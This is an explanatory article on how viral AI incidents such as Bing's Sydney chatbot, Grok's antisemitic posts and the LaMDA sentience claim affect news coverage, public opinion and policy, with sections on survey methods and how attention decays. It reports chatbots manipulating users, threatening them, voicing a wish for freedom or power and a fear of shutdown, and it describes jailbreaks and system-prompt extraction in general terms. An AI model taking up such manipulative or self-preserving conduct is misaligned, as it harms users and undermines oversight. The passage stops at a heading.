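# How Viral AI Incidents Change Public Opinion and Policy

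## What a viral AI incident is and how its effects are measured

A viral AI incident is an event involving an AI system that draws mass attention within days, whether or not it caused harm. Such events have become common since 2022, as chatbots and image generators came into everyday use. In July 2025, for example, people on the social network X shared screenshots of antisemitic posts by Grok, a chatbot that xAI had built into the site. Some praised Adolf Hitler. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* records that the screenshots spread within hours. xAI removed the posts, suspended Grok's text replies for a time and issued a statement.

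The definition depends only on attention, so an incident can be viral without changing anything. Two related terms require more. Political scientists use "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that can push an issue onto officials' agendas, and writers on AI safety use "warning shot" for an event short of catastrophe that makes people take a larger future danger seriously.

The best-known episodes since 2022 differ widely in what happened and in who, if anyone, got hurt.

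| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | Google engineer Blake Lemoine says publicly that LaMDA, the company's chatbot system, is sentient |
| February 2023 | The New York Times publishes a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urges a reporter to leave his wife |
| October 2023 | Girls at Westfield High School, New Jersey, learn that someone has made fake nude images of them with AI |
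| January 2024 | Sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X |
| October 2024 | A Florida mother sues Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over her teenage son's suicide |
| July 2025 | Grok produces posts praising Hitler |
| August 2025 | The parents of a 16-year-old sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over his suicide |
| January 2026 | X users have Grok digitally undress people in photographs |
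| April 2026 | The AI company Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability alarms governments |

The start of an episode is usually easy to date, but the end is much harder. In the Bing case, The New York Times published the conversation on 16 February 2023, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn mostly from the press.

### How few incidents go viral

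Most recorded incidents get far less attention than this. To enter the database, an incident must involve an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the editors had numbered 1,618 incidents by the end of July 2026, including 148 added in the previous three months. Stanford HAI counts 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024. The yearly figure had stayed under 100 until 2022.

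Other collections are larger because they draw on more sources or count more kinds of events. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025), run by an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to scan news in many languages. It logged 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly count up to then, and held about 17,000 entries by mid-September 2026. That total includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, and the threshold for those is low. One entry that month was a speech in which an Australian bank's chief executive warned of job losses. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three databases, kept only cases of actual harm from the OECD's list and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026.

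None of these counts measures attention. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) come closest in *RiskNet*, which used language models to pick 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents out of hundreds of millions of news items, mostly in English and Chinese. Software then grouped the reports that described the same event, which gave 54,386 incidents. Just under 30 per cent of these had a single report, and about 67 per cent had between 2 and 20. Roughly 3.5 per cent, or some 1,900 incidents, had more than 20, and the largest had 151. Among the most-reported incidents, each doubling in the number of reports leaves about a third as many incidents, on the usual reading of the curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the top of the range.

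The 3.5 per cent figure is a rough estimate. The software adds a report to a group only if it matches every report already there, so it tends to split big stories into several groups and make them look smaller than they were. On a test set of 351 known incidents, it produced 476 groups. But 21 reports over several months is a much lower threshold than mass attention within days. A few per cent of incidents seems a fair upper estimate, and the share that went viral is probably well below that.

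Report counts in the AI Incident Database cannot show whether an incident went viral, because they measure how many reports people submitted by hand. Richards and colleagues found between 1 and 58 reports per incident among the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. A handful of submitters, many of them editors, have filed hundreds of reports each.

Even an obscure incident enters a database only after someone notices that an AI system played a part, a journalist writes about it, and an editor or a program finds the article. Companies seldom report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had disclosed fewer than 2 per cent of them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built on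 news therefore favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harms. A harm that nobody wrote about cannot have gone viral, so viral incidents must make up an even smaller share of all AI harms than of database entries.

Entries also vary in how much harm they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024, each describing one suicide, and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries covered somewhere between 10,000 and 110,000 harmful conversations in total, because some reported on a whole company's users and others on a single person.

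Rising incident counts do not show that AI is becoming more dangerous. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three factors that a raw count combines: how often a system does harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. A viral incident can increase reporting without changing the other two, because it prompts reporters and editors to look for similar cases. Atherton describes a small example in which reports of AI-made videos around Kosovo's election prompted a search through older local news. The resulting cluster of Kosovo entries is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen there compared with elsewhere. According to the OECD monitor, incidents have also drawn more coverage lately while shrinking as a share of all AI news.

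Incident counts and commentary on them can become news. A post on the database's blog stated that fraud using deepfakes, meaning AI-made imitations of real people, was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues note that the Guardian ran a story four days later whose headline called the post a study.

### What an episode can change

An AI incident that goes viral can affect awareness, salience, attitudes, policy preferences, the policy agenda and law. Awareness is whether people have heard of the event or the technology behind it. Salience is how much the issue is on their minds, whatever their opinion of it. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of AI or of one use of it, and a policy preference is what someone wants the government to do. Surveys can measure all four. The policy agenda is the set of issues that officials are seriously working on, which can be tracked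 through hearings, bills and official statements. Changes in law are recorded in dated legal texts.

Awareness of AI and attitudes toward it can change independently. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of polling up to early 2025, found that awareness was rising steadily, while the evidence on whether people were becoming more or less favorable toward AI stayed mixed.

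The Westfield case shows the same separation within a single incident. A 14-year-old student, who said that she was one of more than 30 girls whose photographs had been manipulated, started a charity with a website and went to Washington with her mother to press for legislation. Richards and colleagues record that New Jersey then committed itself to drafting a law against AI-made fake nudes, and that Representatives Joe Morelle and Tom Kean Jr. reintroduced a federal bill. The issue had moved up the policy agenda, but federal law had not changed, since a reintroduced bill is still a proposal. Attitudes probably changed little, because few people are likely to have approved of fake nude images of schoolchildren beforehand. A poll of general views of AI that winter might have found no change and missed the main effect, which was on the agenda.

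### Four research designs

The most common evidence on public opinion is the repeated cross-section, a survey that puts the same question to a new sample each time. It shows net change in the population but not who changed. If a tenth of the public grows more worried after an episode and another tenth grows less worried, surveys before and after it will show no net change. According to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*, a Gallup survey released in March 2026 found that the share of Generation Z Americans who felt excited about AI had fallen from 36 to 22 per cent, while the share who felt angry had risen from 22 to 31 per cent. These totals do not show whether the excited people became angry, or lost interest while others became angry. They also do not show what caused the changes.

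A panel survey interviews the same people more than once, so researchers can see how each person's views change. In a small example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk on existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity or its future. The median estimate of that risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and those who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. Surveying a separate sample each time could have shown the overall rise, but not how much each person's estimate changed. However, panel members drop out, often the less interested ones first, and people who expect questions about AI may start to follow the news about it. A panel also lacks a comparison group when everyone in it has lived through the same event.

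The unexpected-event design gives stronger evidence of causation, but it requires a survey that happens to be under way when the event occurs. People interviewed before the event form the control group, and people interviewed after it form the treatment group. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) explains the method's logic, reviews more than 40 published studies that used it, and applies it to French people's satisfaction with their government around the Charlie Hebdo attack of January 2015. The comparison is valid only under two main assumptions.

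Excludability means that the interview date affects answers only through the event. Muñoz and colleagues list several ways this can fail. Something else may happen at the same time, as when the 2016 terrorist attack in Nice fell on Bastille Day. Opinion may already have been drifting, so that almost any cut-off date will seem to mark an effect. Someone may also have chosen the timing, as when a newspaper holds back a scandal until the week it will do the most damage. This last problem is a concern for AI incidents because companies choose their launch dates and lawyers choose when to file suit.

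An event also sets off reactions, which Muñoz and colleagues call collateral events. Within a day or two of a chatbot scandal, the public has heard the company's apology, angry responses from a few politicians and a good deal of expert comment. The design then measures the combined effect of the scandal and these reactions. That is useful for many purposes, but the result may not apply to a similar scandal that draws less reaction.

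Temporal ignorability, the other assumption, means that the date people answer is unrelated to what they would have said. Ordinary fieldwork often violates it, because interviewers may finish one region before starting the next and people who are easy to reach answer early. If the early respondents are older and the late ones younger, an age gap in views of AI will look like an effect of the event. Researchers can compare the two groups on age, region and other recorded traits and adjust for differences, but they cannot adjust for traits they did not record.

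Where both assumptions hold, the estimate still covers only the days of fieldwork after the event, and it averages people who heard about the event with people who did not. If 40 per cent heard, and worry among them rose by 5 points, the survey average rises by 2 points. Bargsted (2025), in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, proposes combining the method with panel data to reduce its problems in establishing cause and effect.

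Randomised survey experiments provide the strongest evidence, but on the narrowest question, which is whether reading about an incident changes people's responses. A random half of the respondents read about an incident and the rest read something neutral. Because chance alone decides who reads what, a difference between the groups that is larger than sampling error suggests that the text caused it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) combined this approach with ordinary polling. One survey asked 1,199 members of an online panel what they thought of various campaign uses of AI. Two experiments then tested how exposure to those uses changes people's reactions, and whether using AI deceptively harms the parties responsible. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards.

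An experiment cannot reproduce the way people experience a viral incident. Respondents read one text, alone and fairly attentively, and answer questions a few minutes later, whereas people encounter a real story repeatedly and hear friends and rival commentators discuss it. If the incident is famous, much of the control group has already heard of it. The experiment then measures the effect of a reminder, and a finding of no effect may mean that opinion had moved before the study began.

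### Sampling error

Suppose one poll before an incident and another after it each interview 1,000 people chosen at random, and about half of each sample say AI worries them. The standard error measures how far a poll's result typically falls from the true share because of chance alone. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 1.58 percentage points when *p* is 0.5 and *n* is 1,000. Multiplying by 1.96 gives each poll's 95 per cent margin of error, about 3.1 points.

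That margin applies to a single poll. The variances of independent samples add, so the standard error of the difference between two such polls is √2 × 1.58, or 2.24 points. The polls must differ by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable at the 95 per cent level. Chance could easily produce a rise from 50 to 53 per cent after an AI scandal, even though a rise of that size would make headlines.

Real polls are usually somewhat less precise because pollsters weight their samples. They count some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education, which usually increases the variance. If weighting raises the variance by half, the threshold grows by a factor of √1.5, to about 5.4 points.

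If opinion shifts by exactly 4.4 points, the threshold for an unweighted pair of polls, the polls will show a significant change only about half the time. To distinguish an observed 2-point difference from sampling error, each poll would need about 4,800 respondents. A panel of 1,000 has a lower threshold because each person's second answer is compared with their first. If answers in the two waves correlate at 0.6, the threshold is about 2.8 points. The unexpected-event design tends to be less precise because it splits one sample into people interviewed before the event and people interviewed after. With 750 before and 250 after, the threshold is about 7.2 points. A finding of "no significant change" after an AI incident will often mean that the survey was too small to detect a change of ordinary size.

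### Three traps

A larger sample does not correct for changes in question wording. If a poll asks whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI, and the pollster later adds "equally concerned and excited" as an option, people from both groups will choose it, and excitement will seem to have fallen sharply between the two surveys. Dreksler and colleagues warn that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame a question, and they found a lack of high-quality studies that track opinion over time. They also describe AI as a shifting concept, so the same wording can mean different things in different years. Someone answering in 2021 may have pictured a robot from a film, while someone answering in 2026 is more likely to think of a chatbot they use.

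The arithmetic above assumes random selection, but many online pollsters use opt-in samples of people who have signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. A steady bias does limited harm to a comparison over time. If a panel always overstates worry by five points, the error cancels when one poll is subtracted from the other. Mengesha and colleagues use the same reasoning when they trust trends in incident data more than totals. The comparison becomes less reliable when the bias changes, for instance because a week of AI headlines draws in more people who care about AI, or because the pollster changes suppliers. Self-selection can be strong. At the Harvard talk, the median audience member put existential risk at 50 per cent before the event began.

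Episodes also cluster, so several can fall between two polls. On 7 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre project, and left a note against data centres. On 10 April, according to The New Republic, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 13 April, Stanford HAI published its AI Index, with figures on how much gloomier the public was than experts about AI and jobs. Claude Mythos Preview was announced the same month. If one poll were taken in March and another in May, no statistical method could determine from those two results alone how much each event contributed to the change. Even a survey that ran from 7 to 13 April would have had only three days of interviews between one event and the next.

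## How news attention rises and falls: the Bing chatbot and early jailbreak reports

An AI incident can change opinion only among people who hear about it, and most people hear about it through the news. The amount and duration of coverage therefore limit how much change in opinion a survey can find afterwards. Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a good case study because the company and the reporters who tested it published dated accounts of nearly every step.

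### February 2023, day by day

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI technology. Only a limited group of testers could use the chatbot at first. Within two days a user had extracted its confidential instructions, and Willison (2023), a software developer's blog, quoted parts of them on 9 February. The instructions gave the chatbot the internal name Sydney, which it had to keep secret. BGR reported that Microsoft soon confirmed that the text was genuine and that Sydney was the code name of an earlier chat project.

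On the evening of 14 February, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described steering it away from ordinary searches. He brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people repress, and encouraged the chatbot to answer without a filter. It wrote that its wishes included being free, powerful and alive. About an hour in, it said it loved him, and it later insisted that he was unhappily married.

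Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, discussed the conversation with Roose the next day, calling it part of the learning process and saying the company might try limiting the length of chats. That night Microsoft posted a review of the first week. *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71 per cent of ratings on the AI's answers were positive, and warned that chats of 15 or more questions could lead to replies in a tone Microsoft had not intended. GeekWire places the post on Wednesday night and Roose's column on Thursday morning, so Microsoft described the problem publicly a few hours before the column made it widely known.

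The Times published the column and the full transcript on 16 February. On 17 February the Associated Press (AP) reported a conversation in which the chatbot had insulted its reporter and compared him to Hitler. The same day, Microsoft announced in its second post in the series that it was limiting users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. According to the company's data, only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

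Users complained, and Microsoft began to relax the limits four days later. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes the company's promise to bring back longer chats. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) record the later steps.

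| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft restricted the Bing chatbot one day after the New York Times story, then took three and a half months to raise the chat limits sixfold. The restrictions were part of the scandal and drew wide coverage, but mostly technology sites reported the later increases.

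### Early jailbreak reports

Stories about "jailbreaks" were already circulating when Bing's chatbot launched. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a chatbot to produce something its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days users were posting screenshots of answers it was supposed to withhold. CNBC covered the practice on 6 February 2023, the day before the Bing announcement, and The Washington Post followed on 14 February, the day of Roose's conversation. Both wrote about a Reddit community whose members shared jailbreaks and compared results.

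OpenAI changed its models in response, and users kept trying new jailbreaks. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, the company reported that the model was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for disallowed content. In April it offered rewards of up to $20,000 for reports of security flaws but excluded jailbreaks. In July, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety described an automated way of finding jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. They had warned OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before publishing. The companies blocked the examples in the paper but had no general fix.

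Jailbreak stories therefore kept returning, whereas the Bing story had one large peak. Jailbreaks also gave companies an easier defence, since the user had set out to get a forbidden answer. When Microsoft's renamed chatbot, Copilot, produced threatening replies in February 2024, the company attributed them to deliberate attempts to bypass its safety filters. It could not so easily say this about Roose, who had pushed the chatbot hard but tried to change the subject once it declared its love.

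### How the story spread

Fortune (2023) reported on 24 February that an earlier version of Sydney had rattled users months before. One user had posted a hostile exchange on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022, but it became a news story only after the Times had put Sydney on its front page.

By February, Microsoft had launched the product with great publicity, and many of the testers were journalists who could look for their own examples. They also had an easily quoted transcript in which the chatbot told a married man to leave his wife, which readers could understand without technical knowledge. Most AI failures, such as a biased credit score or a wrong medical summary, need some explanation.

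News coverage also left out context when it quoted the chatbot. In the transcript, the chatbot presents its list of wishes as how its shadow self would feel if it had one, and it calls the exercise an experiment, not "the real me". Fortune shortened this to a statement that the chatbot wanted to escape its search engine. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023), a post on the AI Incident Database's blog, instead describes the exchange as a kind of improvised theatre in which the chatbot followed its partner's lead. The post appeared on 28 March, almost six weeks after the column.

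Much of the coverage retold conversations that other outlets had had with the chatbot. On 17 February, Fortune (2023) summarised the Times transcript and Prakash (2023), also in Fortune, summarised an exchange from The Washington Post. By the next day, Mollman (2023) was covering the companies' efforts to reassure the public. Retelling also introduced mistakes. Microsoft's notice allowed 50 turns a day, but Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported 50 sessions a day of five turns each, or 250 turns in total.

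Social media reactions to the coverage also became news. On Sunday 19 February, Elon Musk commented "Based AI", internet slang expressing approval, on the AP's report of its conversation with the chatbot. Fortune (2023) ran an article about his comment the next day.

The chatbot could add to the coverage because it searched the web before answering. When the AP reporter asked about its accuracy, it complained about earlier news stories on its mistakes. When Roose asked about its instructions, it replied that hackers had leaked some of them. Each round of reporting gave it more text about the scandal to draw on, which gave testers a good chance of getting another quotable reply.

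Readers also already knew similar stories. Roose compared one moment to a science fiction film in which an engineer runs to pull the plug, and suggested that the model might have drawn on novels in which an AI seduces a human. He also mentioned Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient. Such comparisons help a story spread because readers recognize at once what kind of story it is. They can also lead readers to the wrong explanation. Roose wrote plainly that Sydney was not sentient and could not carry out the acts it described, but the film scene is easier to remember than that caveat.

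### Agenda-setting and availability cascades

The idea that heavy coverage makes an issue seem important goes back to Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972). For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, they interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They compared the issues the voters thought important with those the news emphasised and found a correlation of 0.97. McCombs and Shaw concluded that the news influences which issues people think about (salience) more than their opinions on those issues (attitudes). However, a correlation from a single campaign cannot rule out that editors were following the public's interests, or that editors and voters were responding to the same events.

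Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999) described a stronger effect in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. People tend to judge how common a danger is by how easily they can recall examples, and each report makes examples easier to recall. The danger then seems more plausible, more people talk about it, and their talk produces more reports. In such a cascade, some people adopt the belief because they assume that others know something, and some go along with it because they would lose approval if they doubted it in public. Kuran and Sunstein call those who deliberately start or feed the process "availability entrepreneurs".

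The Bing coverage fits the first half of this account. A few transcripts supplied most of the material, and repetition may well have made the behaviour seem more common than it was. In GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), a story from the US broadcaster NPR, Microsoft vice-president Yusuf Mehdi called the cases "a handful" among a million testers. That count includes only cases that someone made public, so it doesn't give the rate of bad replies. Microsoft put the share of conversations with 50 or more messages, the sort most likely to go wrong, at 1 per cent. If a million testers had held one conversation each, that would mean 10,000 such conversations.

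But the underlying claim was true. Reporters at several outlets, including NPR, independently got strange replies, and Microsoft confirmed that long chats caused problems. Social pressure also partly discouraged alarm, because a technology journalist could call a chatbot disturbing but risked ridicule for calling it conscious. Roose admitted that he had rolled his eyes at Lemoine's claim, and he made a point of saying how crazy his own account sounded.

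### Downs's five stages

Anthony Downs (1972) gave the best-known account of how public interest fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, he described an issue-attention cycle with five stages:

1. A bad condition exists, and some experts or interest groups may worry about it, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly.
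3. People realise how much a solution would cost, in money or in the sacrifices it would require.
4. Interest gradually declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem enters a long period of less attention with occasional revivals, though institutions created earlier may keep working on it.

The support-forum complaint of November 2022 matches the first stage, except that an ordinary user raised the alarm rather than an expert. The alarm of the second stage came between 14 and 17 February 2023. The enthusiasm of that stage, by which Downs meant confidence that society could solve the problem, is harder to find. There had been plenty of enthusiasm for the product itself a week earlier, when Roose wrote that Bing had become his favourite search engine.

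Downs's third stage, in which the public realizes what a solution would require, took a weekend. Microsoft shortened conversations, and users who liked long ones objected at once. In Downs's examples, such as pollution, the public takes months or years to see that a solution would mean higher taxes or a different way of life. The limit was a small inconvenience for Bing's users, and Microsoft could loosen it without asking anyone.

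The last two stages fit better. GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development gave reporters new subjects in March 2023, and few general readers probably noticed the 30-turn limit in June. Interest then revived occasionally, as when Copilot's threats in February 2024 led users to announce that Sydney was back. Downs expected new agencies and programmes to survive, but what remained from this episode was a setting that the company kept weakening.

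The Bing chatbot story looks more like one spike in a longer cycle of attention to AI than a complete cycle of its own. Downs was writing about lasting problems that hurt a minority and stem from arrangements that benefit most people or a powerful few, whereas the Bing chatbot embarrassed a company and unsettled some testers. His stages also have no fixed length or numerical threshold, so almost any story that rises and falls can seem to fit them.

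### How fast attention decays

A half-life gives a more testable description. If a story draws *A*₀ articles on its peak day and coverage halves every *h* days, then coverage after *t* days is

*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

A story that falls from 80 articles a day to 10 in nine days has halved three times, so its half-life is three days. The formula implies that after 30 days its coverage will have halved ten times, to less than a thousandth of the peak.

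Real attention usually has a longer tail. Cristian Candia, Cristian Jara-Figueroa and colleagues (2019), in *The universal decay of collective memory and attention*, studied citations of scientific papers and patents, and online attention to songs, films and biographies. In each case attention fell quickly at first and then slowly. They explain the two speeds by two kinds of memory. Communicative memory depends on people talking about something, while cultural memory depends on records of it. Let *u* be attention sustained by talk and *v* attention sustained by records. Talk fades at rate *p* and turns into records at rate *r*, and attention to the records fades at the slower rate *q*:

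d*u*/d*t* = −(*p* + *r*)*u*

d*v*/d*t* = *ru* − *qv*

If all the attention, *N*, starts as talk, the total at time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = *N*/(*p* + *r* − *q*) × [(*p* − *q*)e^(−(*p* + *r*)*t*) + *r*e^(−*qt*)].

The first term in the brackets soon becomes negligible, and the second forms the tail. Candia and colleagues measured decay over years, so a model of news attention can use the shape of their curve but not their rates. For Bing, the records would include the published transcript, database entries and later articles that cite the case.

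Twitter attention to ChatGPT's launch lasted too long to have peaked on the first day and then halved every three days. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, collected 3,793,601 tweets about ChatGPT from 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023, an average of about 59,000 a day over 64 days. To reach that total with attention halving every three days, the first day would need about 783,000 tweets, and the last day would have fewer than one. Yet on that last day Reuters was reporting an estimate that ChatGPT had the fastest-growing user base on record.

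Now suppose that talk still has a half-life of three days, but that a tenth of the attention leaving it passes into a slower component with a half-life of 60 days. The curve becomes

*S*(*t*) = *N* × [0.895 × 2^(−*t*/3) + 0.105 × 2^(−*t*/60)].

Reaching the same total then takes about 416,000 tweets on the first day. The daily number falls to about 114,000 after a week, 31,000 after 30 days and 21,000 at the end. The slow component starts at about a tenth of the daily tweets but accounts for just over half of the total, and someone who stopped counting after seven days would miss 54 per cent of the tweets. The half-lives are assumptions, because the daily pattern cannot be inferred from a total. But the example shows how a story that seems to be over within a week can receive most of its attention afterwards.

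Neither curve accounts for people who join the conversation later. Rauchfleisch and colleagues estimated the occupations, countries and views of 1.6 million users. People with programming and mathematical skills tended to join early and were more positive, while people in writing jobs joined later and were more sceptical. The conversation became more critical mainly because sceptics joined it, and much less because early enthusiasts changed their minds. Repeated cross-sections of tweets would have shown the more critical tone but not the reason for it.

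### What studies of AI coverage have found

Studies of wider news coverage show which AI risks get attention over a period of years. Two projects by the same team used software to collect English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise and classify the harms described in them. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered 27 countries and found 16,312 articles that reported a negative impact. About 51 per cent of these dealt with societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and 33 per cent with legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7 per cent and environmental harm in 2 per cent. An article could count in more than one category.

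These shares are approximate. GPT-4o's labels often differed from those of the human coders, so the researchers kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the relevant cases. In a check of 1,060 summaries, it put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a more reliable classification and covered the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Countries differed widely, with socioeconomic and environmental risks appearing in 45 per cent of South African articles on AI harms but only 25 per cent of Israeli ones. Human-computer interaction risks, which include unsafe reliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions, were the least common, at 9 per cent overall. This category is probably the closest to Roose's fear that chatbots would learn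 to influence their users, so the Bing episode did not make that fear a leading theme of AI news.

Outlets' politics also affected which subjects they covered. In the US, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets and 25 per cent from left-wing ones, but the two sides often covered different kinds of discrimination and toxic content. Right-wing outlets covered bias against conservatives and Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets covered mortgage algorithms that discriminated against Black and other minority applicants, and a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match. A viral incident can therefore get heavy coverage in some outlets and little in others.

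The researchers could retrieve only about 18 per cent of the articles they had identified in the six countries, largely because of paywalls and dead links. The sample may therefore omit the paywalled article that broke a viral story but include free retellings of it.

Coverage may also have become more negative. Sanguinetti and Palomo analysed newspaper headlines and found more AI coverage and more negative sentiment after ChatGPT's launch, according to *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024).

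### Whether the public and parliaments followed

More news coverage of AI was probably followed by more public attention, but there is little evidence that it was generally followed by more parliamentary attention. The most direct evidence about public attention comes from issues other than AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites a Swedish study in which issues that received more news coverage came to seem more important to the public over time, although issues low on the media's agenda showed no such effect. Polls show that awareness of AI rose over the same years as coverage, but millions of people also started using chatbots then, so news coverage alone cannot explain the rise.

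Bruinsma and colleagues examined who was leading the Swedish debate. They searched opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023, found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, and judged that 74 focused on it. The number grew sharply from January 2023, mostly because of pieces about near-term risks. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 and politicians 14, and no politician wrote about long-term or existential risk. The researchers describe Sweden's parliament as "relatively silent" on AI despite the growing debate, but they did not count speeches or bills, and 74 opinion pieces are a small sample. The researchers see the European Union as the main source of new rules, but the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT or Sydney made headlines.

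The Bing episode reached the US Senate in July 2023, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Roose's conversation in testimony that called for stronger regulation of AI. By then Microsoft had raised the limit to 30 turns per conversation.

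## What people believed after claims that a chatbot was sentient

Eight months before the Bing chatbot wrote about wanting to be alive, a Google engineer claimed that another chatbot, LaMDA, was sentient, meaning that it could feel. Unlike most viral AI incidents, this one centred on a factual claim that people could believe or reject. A national survey had asked Americans about sentient AI roughly six months before the engineer's claim, and the researchers repeated the questions in 2023.

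### The LaMDA affair

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was a research system for generating chatbots. Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) reports that Blake Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI group, and Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) says his task was to check the system for bias. In March 2022, he and a colleague interviewed LaMDA about whether it was sentient and wrote up the result for other Google engineers.

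Lemoine raised the subject by telling LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. It agreed and said it was "in fact, a person". Later it described a deep fear of being turned off, which it said would be exactly like death. The transcript is weak evidence of feelings, because the questions invited these answers. LaMDA also said that spending time with friends and family gave it joy, and Lemoine himself pointed out that it often described things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom. In the public version of the transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) explains that he and his colleague joined several chat sessions together and edited some of their own prompts, but none of LaMDA's replies.

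The Washington Post broke the story on Saturday 11 June 2022. By the next day other outlets, including Fortune, were repeating Lemoine's comparison of LaMDA to a child who happened to know physics (Prater, 2022, *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*). Google said it had investigated his claims and found them baseless. It had put him on paid leave for leaking confidential information and for other actions, which it said included trying to hire a lawyer for the chatbot. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reported on 23 June that Lemoine disputed the detail about the lawyer. He said LaMDA had asked for one and he had only made the introduction.

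AI researchers rejected the claim almost unanimously. Kahn (2022) collected their reactions within two days of the story in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the claim "nonsense on stilts" and explained that a model trained to predict patterns in human dialogue will produce convincing imitations of it. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson compared Lemoine to a dog that hears a gramophone and thinks its master is inside.

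The same researchers disagreed about who was to blame for the mistake. Miles Brundage of OpenAI thought it showed how easily people confuse intelligence with consciousness, and did not think his company had contributed. The linguist Emily Bender replied sarcastically that the company apparently saw no link between its claims of progress towards human-like AI and people's beliefs about chatbots. Four months earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had tweeted that large language models might be "slightly conscious".

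Google dismissed Lemoine on 22 July, and he announced it hours later while recording a podcast with Kantrowitz, the journalist who broke the news in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (2022). Google called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said LaMDA had been through 11 reviews, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*. But Google said it dismissed him because he had persistently broken its employment and data security policies, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022).

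### Belief before and after

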